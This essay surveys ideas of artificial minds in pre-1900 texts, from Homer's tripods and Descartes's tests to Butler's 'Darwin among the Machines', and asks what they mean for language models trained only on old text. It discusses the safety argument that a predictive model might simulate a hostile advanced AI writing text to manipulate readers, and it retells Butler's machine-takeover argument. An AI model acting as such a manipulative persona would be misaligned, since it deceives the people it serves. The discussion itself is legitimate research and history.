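# Ideas of artificial minds in text from before 1900, and what they mean for language models trained only on old text

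## Why someone would train a language model only on old text

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Most learn from a vast amount of recent writing, much of it from the web. A historical model learns only from digitised books, newspapers, scientific journals, court records and other text written before a chosen date, usually decades or centuries ago. Researchers build historical models to test methods of forecasting and to study the past. Some people in AI safety are also interested in them because a model trained only on text by human authors may be less likely to imitate a dangerous machine. But people wrote a good deal about thinking machines before anyone built a computer, and whether this approach works depends partly on what they wrote.

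### How a model learns from a corpus

Training starts with a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns to predict. Software splits the corpus into tokens, the units a model reads, which average about three quarters of an English word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns grammar and facts without anyone entering them by hand, because they make the next token easier to predict.

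For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on the collection, going through it a little more than two and a half times.

Leaving modern text out of a model's training data measurably changes what the model expects. Researchers measure what a model has learned by its surprisal, which expresses in bits how improbable the model finds a piece of text. A token with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p*, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit and a probability of one in 1,024 gives 10. Researchers divide the total by the text's length in bytes to compare models. Kocur (2026) did this in *Wieszcz-XIX* for models trained from scratch on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. For the largest of them, surprisal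 was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for vocabulary from after 1918 than for vocabulary of the period. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the model rated the newer words between eight and nine times less likely per byte. Modern Polish models showed no such gap.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue a text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training, a later and usually much smaller round of training, turns the base model into one that answers. This step is awkward for a historical model because the usual training examples come from living people or modern AI systems. Luo and colleagues instead made answers out of old books, keeping an answer only if every word in it, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this", appeared in the passage it came from. They still used a modern model to write the questions for their first thousand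 examples, and had people review them.

For the safety question, it helps to think of a base model purely as a predictor of what text would appear in a given situation, as Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues do in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). On their account, a prompt works as evidence. The predictor infers what state of the world would most likely have led to those words and then predicts what would follow, a process they call conditioning. The inference can run backwards in time. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. A good predictor also has to infer who wrote the text. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed a related idea, that models learn during pretraining to simulate characters from their training text, including fictional ones. Such a learned character is called a persona. Neither account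 is settled. Hubinger and colleagues themselves list rival descriptions of a language model, including a loose collection of heuristics.

### Cutoff dates and what slips past them

A model's builders try to keep text from after the cutoff date out of the pretraining corpus, but they don't always succeed. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a model's designers report from the effective cutoff, which is the date that fits the model's demonstrated knowledge. The two can differ even for an ordinary modern model.

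The usual problem with old text is leakage, which happens when later information gets into a corpus that is supposed to exclude it. It can come from library stamps, notices added by scanning services, and wrong dates in catalogues. Kocur checked 3,978 documents from the Internet Archive and found 13 scans from lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. None of them had been caught using the catalogue's date field. Even small leaks can show up in a model's answers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of the New Deal's laws.

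Some passages that look like leaked modern text are genuinely old. Kocur's search for late dates found a 1908 loan with repayments running to 1968 and a 1905 comic sketch set in 1953. Both belong in the corpus because the text itself is old. Old writing about thinking machines is not leakage either, so a builder who enforced the cutoff date perfectly would still include it.

A cutoff sets only the latest date of the training text, so a model with a 1930 cutoff doesn't necessarily answer as if it were 1930. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian describes asking 100 separate copies of talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. So for any cutoff, the relevant question is what the whole corpus contains, back to its oldest text.

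### What historical models are for

Researchers often call these models "vintage" language models. The name comes from the AI researcher Owain Evans, whose talk *Vintage Large Language Models* defined one as a model trained on data up to a particular date, which could be 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. Evans conceded that nobody could get leakage down to zero, because people in the present decide which records of the past to keep. (That presumably favours old authors who turned out to be right about something.)

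The first of Evans's motives is forecasting. Testing whether a method makes language models good at predicting future events means waiting years for the answers, and testing it on past events is useless if the model has already read how they turned out. Luo and colleagues call this problem lookahead bias, because a model that seems to predict an event may only be remembering it. A model trained only on text up to 2019 avoids this problem. It hasn't read about the following five years, so a tester can ask about them and mark the answers immediately.

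Evans proposed using the same approach to test invention. One model would be trained on text up to 1989 to see whether it can come up with the web or quantum computing, and another on text up to 1600 to see how it does with Newton's laws. In a similar test of programming, Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python code and asked them to write new programs. The models got some right, but only one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

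Another reason is to study the past. Evans called this time travel, and it could include talking to someone from 1700 or asking how surprising Shakespeare's plays were given everything written before them. Psychologists have proposed something similar in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, they imagine comparing how Vikings, Romans and early modern Japanese would behave in economic games, using models in place of the people. They also acknowledge the problem that elites wrote most of the surviving texts.

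Underwood and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, warn that a modern model told to imitate the past may bring in present-day knowledge and assumptions, however carefully it is prompted. Kocur found a small example of this. Given a passage in nineteenth-century Polish spelling, the historical models continued in that spelling, while the modern ones kept it only in part. Prompting a modern model would still be far cheaper, and Underwood and colleagues call pretraining on period text an expensive, brute-force solution. As a compromise, Evans suggested training a model on everything, with a date attached to each document, so that a user could ask for a given year. That might be enough for some historical work, but it looks much less useful for safety, because the model would still have learned from the later text.

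Hubinger and colleagues give a safety motive, which is not among the motives in Evans's talk. Their argument is that a predictor's output depends on what kind of author it treats as likely. They compare two predictors shown an exceptionally strong game of chess, one in 1990 and one in 2022. In 1990 the most likely explanation was a pair of brilliant human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a powerful predictor asked for brilliant research may give a high probability to an advanced AI having written it, and so produce what such an AI would write. If the predicted AI is hostile, the output could be designed to manipulate the reader. A predictor trained only on text from the past should give that explanation a much lower probability and continue to predict human authors. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as one of several possible remedies,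 and they expect it to make the predictor considerably less useful.

### Artificial minds before computers

The difficulty is that people wrote about artificial minds long before they could build any. This matters because Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model can predict text by a dangerous AI without having seen any. In their view, it needs only to understand that hostile, very capable AIs could exist and might try to do dangerous things. They had modern models in mind, and it is unclear whether a Victorian novel could supply that understanding.

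A made thing has artificial agency if it reasons or acts toward goals, rather than only moving or calculating. Old texts seldom present artificial agency in full, and they present it alongside related ideas, so it is useful to describe what a text contains using six features that a made thing may have.

1. **It moves by itself.** In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus builds wheeled tripods that roll to the gods' assembly and home again.
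2. **It calculates or reasons.** Ada Lovelace's notes of 1843 explain how Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that he designed and never finished, could work out a series of numbers.
3. **It converses.** In the second part of *Don Quixote* (1615), a head that looks like bronze answers questions from the guests at a house in Barcelona.
4. **It has aims of its own.** The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) demands a companion, and takes revenge when its maker breaks his promise.
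5. **It surpasses or displaces its makers.** Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper letter of 1863, argued that machines were evolving and would succeed humanity as the dominant form of life.
6. **It writes text that could pass for a person's.** In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a professor has a frame full of movable words which, he promises, will let the most ignorant person write books of philosophy and poetry.

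These features don't always appear together, because the writers wanted different things from their machines. Homer's tripods move by themselves but don't speak. Lovelace credited the Analytical Engine with remarkable powers of calculation but denied that it could originate anything. Swift was mocking scholars, and his frame produces sentences without a mind, since pupils crank the handles and write down whatever happens to make sense. Butler's machines can take over without talking to anyone, because people feed and repair them. Shelley's creature comes closest to having all the features, since it reasons, argues and wants things. But it is made of flesh, so a reader might reasonably doubt that it teaches anyone much about machines.

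The features also differ in how much they matter for safety. Descriptions of a self-propelled tripod give a language model no basis for predicting that a machine wrote the essay it is continuing. Descriptions of a machine that writes passable prose might, and a machine that writes such prose for its own purposes is almost exactly what Hubinger and colleagues worry about. A corpus could be full of clockwork ducks and mechanical flute players and still contain very little about machines of that kind.

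Having a concept is different from believing that anything in the world matches it. In *Don Quixote*, a talking head amazes the guests. Cervantes then explains that a young man in the room below is speaking through a tube. A reader learns the idea of a made thing that converses, and also learns to suspect that a person is hidden behind it. A language model has the concept if it can sensibly continue a story about a thinking machine. It has something like the belief if, given an ordinary letter or treatise with no machines in it, it assigns a non-negligible probability to a machine having written it. A model could continue the story very well and still put that probability close to zero.

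## Artificial servants and talking machines in texts before 1800

Classics scholar Adrienne Mayor traces the idea of artificial, lifelike beings to myths at least 2,700 years old, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines earliest concepts of artificial intelligence, robots in ancient myths*. Historians usually trace it back only to the self-moving devices of the Middle Ages. Most of the beings in the early texts are servants or guards. They move by themselves and some can speak, but hardly any want something their owners don't.

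### Servants and guards in the ancient world

In Book 18 of Homer's *Iliad*, the lame god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens as well as self-moving tripods. The handmaidens look like living girls and hurry to support him when he gets up from his anvil. They have understanding, speech and strength, and the gods have given them skill in handiwork. They could presumably converse, though Homer gives them no dialogue, and they have no aims beyond helping their master. Homer credits the gods but doesn't otherwise explain how the handmaidens work. Hephaestus's twenty bellows also take orders, and blow harder or softer as the work requires.

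In *The Politics*, Aristotle used the tripods to explain why households needed slaves. He describes a slave as a living tool, then supposes that every tool could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". If a shuttle could weave by itself and a plectrum could play the lyre, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. A tool that anticipates what someone wants must do some reasoning as well as move. These tools would replace only servants and slaves, leaving the masters in charge. Aristotle didn't believe such tools existed or expect that they would.

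The bronze giant Talos appears in the story of the Argonauts, which a Greek poet retold in the third century BC. Talos walks round Crete three times a day and breaks rocks off the cliffs to keep ships away. The sorceress Medea bewitches his eyes, he grazes his ankle on a crag, and the fluid that keeps him alive runs out like molten lead. He moves by himself and does a job, but he doesn't speak. It isn't clear that anyone made him, because in this version he is the last of a race of bronze men, while in others Hephaestus built him.

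A story in Book 5 of the *Liezi* goes further in making a figure pass for a person. This Daoist text reached its final form in the fourth century AD and may preserve much older material. In the story, an artificer named Yan Shi presents King Mu with a figure that walks, sings in tune when he touches its chin, and dances when he touches its hand. The king can hardly believe it isn't alive. When it winks at the court ladies and makes advances to them, he is furious and is about to have Yan Shi executed. Yan Shi pulls the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. It has a full set of artificial organs, and the king finds that it can't make a sound without its heart, see without its liver, or walk without its kidneys. The figure moves by itself, and its wink is about the only hint in these ancient stories that an artificial figure has aims of its own.

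Indian texts describe mechanical guards around the relics of the Buddha. Karp (2021), in *The Relics of the Buddha and the Elixir of Immortality*, translates a fifth-century version by the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa. A god builds a device that spins as fast as the wind and carries wooden figures that hold swords and do nothing but move. More than two centuries later, King Asoka finds the relic chamber but can't get past the device until the same god, disguised as a village boy, shoots an arrow into the joint that holds it together.

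Mayor retells a stranger version in The Conversation's *Robots guarded Buddha's relics in a legend of ancient India*. In it, the Greek-speaking West has robots that trade, farm, and catch and execute criminals. They also hunt down any robot maker who leaves the country with the secret. A young Indian steals the plans and sews them into his thigh. The robots kill him, but his son uses the plans to build the guards. The robots that kill their makers are enforcing the rules of the society that built them, rather than rebelling. Most scholars date the legend to the medieval period, but Mayor thinks it could be much older.

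Whether a historical model's corpus includes a story depends less on the story's date than on the date and language of the available copies. Lionel Giles published his English translation of the Yan Shi story in 1912. Cohen's *I, Yantra* contains the first English translations of many of the Indian tales. A model trained on English text from before 1800 would almost certainly have none of these stories in its training data, although they are more than a thousand years older than its cutoff date.

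### Brazen heads, golems and the line between magic and mechanism

In medieval Europe, the artificial beings that talk are mostly brazen heads, which legend attributed to famous scholars. Around 1125 the English monk William of Malmesbury wrote that Gerbert of Aurillac, who became Pope Sylvester II, had cast one under a favourable arrangement of the planets. It spoke only when asked a question, and answered truthfully with yes or no. In Robert Greene's play *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay*, from about 1590, the head makes three short remarks about time while the friar who built it sleeps.

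The golem, an artificial man in Jewish legend, usually can't speak. In the Babylonian Talmud, which scholars compiled by about the sixth century, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira talks to him, gets no reply, concludes that he is artificial and tells him to return to dust. The idea of using conversation to tell a made man from a real one is at least that old. In a version that the German scholar Christoph Arnold recorded in 1674, a clay servant does the housework and grows larger every day until it is too strong for its maker, though it doesn't seem to want anything. The maker tricks it into bending down so that he can erase a letter from its forehead, and the clay collapses on him and kills him.

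Brazen heads and golems are not machines in the modern sense. The linguist Mark Liberman excluded both from his search for the first conversing automaton in literature because they were magical or depended on alchemy. The distinction would have seemed less obvious at the time. The historian E. R. Truitt, quoted in a reader's comment on Language Log's *The first conversing automaton*, argues that medieval Europeans learned to build complex automata without giving up their belief in supernatural causes. Someone who saw a statue move or heard it talk could attribute this to engineering, the influence of the stars or a demon, and their choice depended a good deal on who they were. For example, the goldsmiths who built a mechanical angel in London in 1377 knew how it worked.

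The two explanations were still closely linked in the seventeenth century. The French librarian Gabriel Naudé coined the word "android" in a 1625 book that defended great men of the past against accusations of magic.

A language model trained on these texts probably wouldn't learn a single category of thinking machines, because talking heads would appear near demons and astrology, and clockwork would appear near fountains and church decorations. A story in which the planets make a head speak gives a reader no reason to think that a sufficiently good clock would speak too, so the model may be less likely to make that inference, which is the one that matters for safety.

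### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes made that connection explicitly in Part V of his *Discourse on Method* (1637), but denied that it would ever work. One commenter at Language Log is puzzled that histories of AI so seldom cite the passage. Riskin (2016), in *Frolicsome Engines*, thinks Descartes almost certainly visited the water-powered grottoes at the royal palace of Saint-Germain-en-Laye. Descartes described gardens where a visitor who stepped on the wrong tile made a mechanical bathing Diana hide in the reeds, and a visitor who followed her brought out a Neptune with a trident.

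Descartes argued that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and shape of an ape from a real ape, but that two tests would always distinguish a machine in human shape from a real person.

The first test is whether a machine can use language to express thoughts. Descartes concedes that a machine could utter words, even in response to touch. A touch in one place might make it ask what the person wants, and a touch in another might make it cry out that it is hurt. (The garden statues worked in much the same way.) But he denies that it could arrange words in different ways to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the least intelligent people can.

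The second test is how many different things the machine can do. Descartes allows that machines might do many things as well as people, or better. But he says they would fail at others, and that these failures would show they were acting from the arrangement of their parts and without knowledge. He argues that reason is a universal instrument that works on every occasion, while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. A machine that could cope with everything in life would therefore need far more organs than any machine could hold. Descartes calls such a machine "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes.

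The weak step in Descartes's argument is his claim about organs. If one mechanism can produce an open-ended range of behaviour, nobody has to build in a separate reply for each situation in life. Language models are mechanisms of this kind. But Descartes was generalising from the machines he knew, and his claim was true of them.

Descartes argued that no machine could reply appropriately to everything people say, and to make that argument he had to describe such a machine precisely. A reader, or a model trained on the passage, can therefore learn the concept from a text that rejects it. Removing only the texts in which writers claim thinking machines are possible would leave this one in the corpus.

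The rejection might still help with safety. Descartes treats an apt reply as certain proof of a human being, so a predictor that learned his view would have the concept of a machine author but would attribute any fluent letter or treatise to a person.

### Machines that reason and machines that write

Later writers were less sure that a machine couldn't think. Thomas Hobbes opens *Leviathan* (1651) by asking why people shouldn't say that automata, such as watches, have an artificial life. The heart, he suggests, is only a spring, and the joints are wheels. He describes the state as an artificial man, bigger and stronger than a natural one, which people make for their own protection. It can overpower its makers, but it hardly counts as a machine because it consists of them. Elsewhere Hobbes describes reasoning as a kind of reckoning, or adding and subtracting. Blaise Pascal had published a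 description of his adding machine in 1645, so a reader could have concluded that a machine might reason, though Hobbes doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who also built a calculating machine, used an imaginary thinking machine to argue that mechanics can't explain perception. In the *Monadology*, which he wrote in 1714, he asks the reader to imagine a machine whose structure lets it think, feel and perceive, enlarged until someone could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing against each other but nothing that explains a perception. Unlike Descartes, Leibniz doesn't discuss how such a machine would behave or whether it could hold a conversation. Behaviour is what matters for a model that predicts text, so the mill passage gives less reason than Descartes's *Discourse* to rule out a machine author.

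The clearest early case of a machine that writes is the word frame in Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, owned by a professor at the academy of Lagado. It is twenty feet square and holds small wooden blocks on wires, with every word of the language pasted on them in all its moods, tenses and declensions. For six hours a day, forty pupils turn iron handles to change the order of the words. After each turn, thirty-six of them read along the lines and dictate any three or four words that could form part of a sentence to the other four. The professor already has several large volumes of these broken sentences. He intends to piece them together into a complete body of all the arts and sciences, and he wants public money for five hundred more frames.

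The professor says he has calculated the proportions in which particles, nouns, verbs and other parts of speech occur in books, and built the frame to match. Like a language model, the frame uses statistics of existing text to produce new text, though its statistics are very crude. In the first century BC, Cicero had doubted that letters thrown on the ground at random would ever form a single line of verse. Neither text describes a machine that intends to say something, so a reader could learn from them at most that writing could exist without a writer.

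### Speaking machines and a false chess player

Eighteenth-century engineers gave writers real examples to argue from. According to Riskin, the automata that Jacques Vaucanson built in the 1730s were the first to actually do what they appeared to do. His flute player had flexible lips, jointed fingers and bellows for lungs, and it could play a flute that a visitor had brought. His mechanical duck seemed to digest grain, but the digestion was faked.

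Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, took Vaucanson's work as evidence about people. *Man a Machine*, which he published in 1747, argues that thought comes from the organisation of the body and needs no separate soul. He adds that a talking machine would take even more skill to build than the flute player, but that nobody could any longer regard it as impossible, which directly contradicts Descartes. On his view, humans are machines that talk, so a built machine could in principle talk too. Of the pre-1800 texts discussed here, La Mettrie's comes closest to asserting that a machine could converse by mechanical means alone.

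In the late 1700s, builders made machines that spoke, although none could hold a conversation. In 1778 a Frenchman named Mical designed a pair of heads that recited praise of Louis XVI to each other. About ten years later the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen made a machine with bellows, an ivory glottis and a leather vocal tract, which could say phrases such as "come with me to Paris". The Jaquet-Droz family of Swiss clockmakers had already built a mechanical boy that could write any message of up to forty characters, but someone had to set the message first.

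Kempelen was better known for a chess-playing figure in Turkish dress, which he built in 1769. Chess requires reasoning and players try to win, so the figure appeared to have both reason and a goal. A succession of skilled human players hid in its pedestal. Kempelen all but admitted this, saying that his main achievement was the illusion. Riskin argues that audiences no doubt knew it was a hoax but were fascinated because it raised the question of whether a machine could reason. Reports of the figure would teach a model the same suspicion as the talking head in *Don Quixote*.

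### What corpora ending in 1650, 1750 and 1800 would contain

A corpus of English text ending in 1650 would contain most of the basic ideas about artificial minds. George Chapman had translated the *Iliad* by 1611, and an English version of the *Discourse on Method* came out in 1649. So the corpus could include moving figures, artificial servants that understand and speak, and a detailed account of a conversing machine. Including French text would add Pascal's calculating machine. But the machines that reason or converse are either made by gods and magicians or, according to Descartes, impossible. None of the texts describes anything close to a machine that writes like a person. A 1650 cutoff would also leave very little text to train on.

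Texts from 1650 to 1750 make more difference to a corpus than those from 1750 to 1800. They add Hobbes's artificial life, Swift's mechanical writing frame, and La Mettrie's serious argument that a machine might talk, which was first translated into English in 1749. A corpus would include Leibniz's mill only if it had Latin or German texts, since no English translation appeared until the nineteenth century.

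Moving the cutoff to 1800 mostly adds reports of working models and exhibitions, including machines that spoke and one that apparently played chess. These illustrate features that earlier texts had already described. There are still almost no machines that have aims of their own or replace humanity. The closest example is Arnold's overgrown clay servant, which works by magic and appeared in a Latin book.

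## Thinking engines, evolving machines and androids in texts from 1800 to 1930

Nineteenth-century writers described machines that want things and machines that take over from people, both of which were mostly missing from earlier texts. They also began to tell stories about people who turn out to be machines, reversing the old story of a talking head with a person hidden inside.

### Artificial people who pass for real ones

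In "Automata" (1814), by the German writer E. T. A. Hoffmann, a mechanical figure in Turkish dress looks much like Kempelen's chess player but answers questions instead of playing chess. Visitors whisper in its ear, and some of its replies touch on secrets that no showman could know. Two friends who investigate assume that some person is giving the answers, but they are puzzled by how that person knows so much, and Hoffmann never explains it.

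Hoffmann reversed the situation in "The Sandman" (1816). A student called Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, a clockwork figure whom a professor passes off as his daughter. She dances in perfect time and answers everything he tells her with "Ah, ah!", which he takes for deep understanding, though most people find her dull. When the fraud comes out, men in the town start to worry that their own sweethearts are machines. They ask them to sing and dance a little off the beat, and to talk in a way that shows some thought, which is more or less Descartes's first test. A reader of the story learns to suspect that a person might be a machine, and a language model would need to allow for a similar possibility before it attributed an ordinary letter to a machine.

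The creature in *Frankenstein* (1818) also passes for human, as long as nobody can see him. He learns to speak by spying on a family in a cottage, and he reads Milton, Plutarch and Goethe. When he talks to the family's blind father, the old man takes him for an unlucky traveller. After murdering Victor Frankenstein's young brother, he plants a portrait the boy was wearing on a servant, and she hangs for the crime. He also leaves taunting messages for Frankenstein on trees and stones. So by 1818 English fiction had an artificial being that could write and deceive, although he doesn't use his written messages to deceive.

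Shelley also raised the possibility that such beings might replace humanity. Frankenstein refuses to finish the creature's companion because he imagines the pair having children. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his fear that "a race of devils" would put the survival of the human species in doubt. The novel appeared 45 years before Butler's letter, but Frankenstein fears creatures that are born, not machines like the ones Butler wrote about.

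### Engines that calculate, infer and write verse

In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person controlled Kempelen's chess player, but his main reason was a bad one. The showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting the figure in America at the time, and Poe compared it with Babbage's calculating machine. He accepted that a machine could calculate, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before. In chess, the opponent's free choice comes between one move and the next, so Poe concluded that no machine could play and that the figure's moves were "regulated by mind, and by nothing else". He also thought a real chess machine would always win, and this one sometimes lost.

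Riskin has assigned Poe's essay to engineering students, who couldn't see why a machine shouldn't respond to each move. Descartes had already accepted that a machine could react to what people did to it. But Poe's view circulated well beyond the people who read his essay. In June 1836 the New-York Spectator, in its *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, summarised his case, including that Maelzel's attendant was always missing during a game.

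Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843) contains an answer to Poe, though she doesn't mention him. It says that Babbage's Analytical Engine can change what it is doing whenever a specified event occurs, an ability that a chess machine would need. Babbage himself argued in his 1864 memoirs that an automaton could play any game of skill.

More broadly, Lovelace argued that the engine separates operations from the things it operates on. Punched cards, an idea Babbage borrowed from the Jacquard loom, specify the operations, and the numbers go in separately. The engine could therefore work on anything whose relations follow suitable rules. She suggested that it might compose music of any complexity if someone could express the rules of harmony in that form.

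Lovelace then set a limit, writing that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It can do what people know how to order it to do, and it can follow a mathematical analysis but can't anticipate new truths. This is in some tension with her claim about music, since a piece that nobody has heard before seems original. She would presumably have given the credit to whoever wrote the rules. Luigi Menabrea, whose article she was translating, had drawn a similar line in *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*. He divided mathematical work into a mechanical part, which matter can carry out, and a part that needs reasoning and belongs to the understanding. A language model trained on these texts would learn about a general-purpose machine for manipulating symbols, and also that such a machine can't originate anything.

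John Clark's Eureka, a machine that composed Latin verse, went on show in London in 1845. It produced lines of hexameter, the metre of Virgil, at about one a minute. Every line had six words in the same grammatical order, and the machine selected each word from a set that fit the metre in that position. This allowed about 26 million possible lines, all of which scanned and most of which made a vague sort of sense. A reader shown one line could easily have taken it for a schoolboy's work. Eureka was close to a working version of Swift's word frame, but it didn't need forty pupils to operate it.

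By 1870 the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons had built a machine that drew conclusions from premises. It looked like a small upright piano, with keys for logical terms. It started by displaying every possible combination of the terms and their opposites, then removed those that contradicted the premises the user typed in. If the premises were that iron is a metal and that metals are elements, it removed every combination in which something was iron but not a metal, or a metal but not an element. In all the remaining combinations that included iron, the iron was an element, which was the conclusion. In 1887 the American philosopher Charles Peirce compared such machines with Swift's frame and, like Lovelace, objected that they lacked all originality and couldn't find their own problems.

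In an 1874 lecture, the biologist T. H. Huxley argued that animals are automata whose consciousness affects their behaviour no more than a steam whistle affects a locomotive, and that people are conscious automata too. One of his cases was a French sergeant with a head wound who fell into trances, in which he seemed unable to hear, smell or taste. During one trance he wrote to his general, recommending himself for a medal. Huxley thought nobody could prove whether the man was conscious at the time. If he wasn't, something like a machine had written a sensible letter with an obvious purpose, though in this case the machine was a human being. Descartes's inference from apt language to a thinking mind would then fail.

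### Butler's argument

Samuel Butler was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read *On the Origin of Species*. Some of the ideas he would use were already in print. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) on the awful spectacle of machines making machines. It also quotes the botanist Asa Gray, who explained natural selection in 1860 by asking readers to suppose that boats could have offspring. Gray meant the comparison only as an illustration, but Butler turned it into a prediction, which he develops roughly as follows in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863).

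1. Machines have developed from the lever to the steamship much faster than animals or plants ever changed.
2. They evolve by selection. People keep the designs that are useful to them, and this does for machines what natural selection does for living things. Machines even have vestigial organs. The little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe is all that remains of a base on which the pipe once stood.
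3. Builders keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power will eventually do for machines what intellect has done for people.
4. Machines depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. This makes people useful to machines, so the machines will probably treat them well, as people treat horses and dogs.
5. That dependence may not last, since machines already help to make other machines.
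6. Meanwhile, more people spend their lives tending machines every day. Machine supremacy is only a matter of time.
7. People should therefore destroy every machine at once. If they can't, that proves they are already slaves.

In the last step, Butler counts any refusal as evidence for his case. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on machines wanting anything. He says that their minds will be perfectly calm, free of ambition and of all wants. They win because people find them useful, and they don't need to scheme, lie or speak to do so. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument without having any reason to expect machines to write.

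One objection is that machines don't evolve as animals do, because people consciously choose which ones to make. *Babbage Meets Darwin* found this objection in a Theosophical newsletter of 1910. But Butler had already included human choice in the second step of his argument, where he thought people would keep choosing better machines until the machines no longer needed people.

Butler himself made a better objection in *Lucubratio Ebria*, which the same newspaper printed in 1865 and which he wrote as if correcting another correspondent. He says it is a mistake to treat machines as separate beings that will triumph over humanity, because they are extra limbs and therefore part of it. In his account, the process began when an ape picked up a stick. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. The struggle is then between people with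 more limbs and people with fewer, and Butler suggests, not very seriously, that the rich are the more highly developed species.

He put both views into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has got rid of its machines. The narrator translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its writer also argues that machines could become more conscious. Anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have denied that it could ever produce minds, but it did. So machines may gain more consciousness later, even though they have little now. The writer points to a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots straight towards the light. If the potato is in some sense conscious, then advanced machines may be too. If it isn't, then conscious people must descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could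 likewise descend from unconscious ones.

The writer also suggests that machines may in time hear for themselves and develop speech as intricate as human speech. In his day, when one steam engine whistles to another, the second gets out of the way only because its driver hears the sound. He doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on "the moral sense of any machine". He fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine, and wants people to stop them while they still can. These few lines are closer to present-day worries about AI than anything in the 1863 letter. But he immediately wonders whether machines might be better off without language, and drops the subject.

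He answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system by pointing out that red clover has one, even though it needs bees to pollinate it. He also argues that people have become so reliant on machines that if every machine vanished, along with the knowledge of how to make them, humanity would die out within weeks. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes the machines in his account as now living on people almost like parasites, by exploiting their preference for material comfort.

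The Erewhonians fought a civil war over the question and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They chose that cutoff after years of arguing over whether to spare a certain mangle, a machine for pressing laundry. A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs, but he loses the argument. In the preface to a later edition of *Erewhon*, Butler says he based this reply on his second newspaper article.

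### How seriously Butler meant it

Readers have disagreed about this ever since the novel came out. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the blogger lukeprog (2012) begins a timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk with the 1863 letter, and presents the letter's worry and proposal as sincere. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Butler, Samuel* instead treats the novel's chapters on machines as a harsh parody meant to reduce Darwin's theory to absurdity.

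In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Samuel Butler called the takeover of humanity by machines an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first worked out for fun. He said he had put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily an ingenious person could defend an absurd idea. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion*, a famous defence of Christianity by the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. In a preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he wrote that nothing could be further from his intention than to laugh at Darwin. In a later letter to Darwin, he mentioned that he had cleared himself of intending any "villainy by the machines".

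He had an obvious reason to reassure Darwin, whom he admired and had apparently insulted, but his account is consistent and fits what he did next. It was several years before he rejected natural selection as Darwin explained it, so the encyclopedia's interpretation of the novel may be influenced by that later quarrel. He also says that the view of machines as limbs led him to a theory of heredity that he still thought sound decades afterwards. He probably took the idea of machines as limbs fairly seriously and the idea of a machine takeover much less so. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired him, described his technique as muddling the actual with the impossible until readers can't tell them apart.

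Butler's sincerity matters less for training a language model than for writing his biography, because the steps of his argument are in the text whether or not he believed them. His jokes and his pseudonym (he signed the 1863 letter "Cellarius") might still lead a model to associate such arguments with comic writing and not with engineering treatises.

### Machines with minds after Butler

The most detailed plan for a learning machine in this period would probably be missing from any historical model's corpus, because it was not published until 1994 and a builder who sorts documents by publication date would leave it out. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, presented it around 1867 in "Ye Machine", a talk to a discussion club in Cambridge. *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains that whenever two of the machine's wheels turn together, it joins them with a loose band, which tightens with each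 repetition. Eventually turning one wheel also turns the other, so the machine has learned an association. It can also learn from the good or bad results of its actions, and a second layer of wheels lets it think through events before they happen. Marshall imagined it making slightly different copies of itself, which would then compete for fuel. He supposed that a very powerful one might discover laws unknown to people and dig its own coal.

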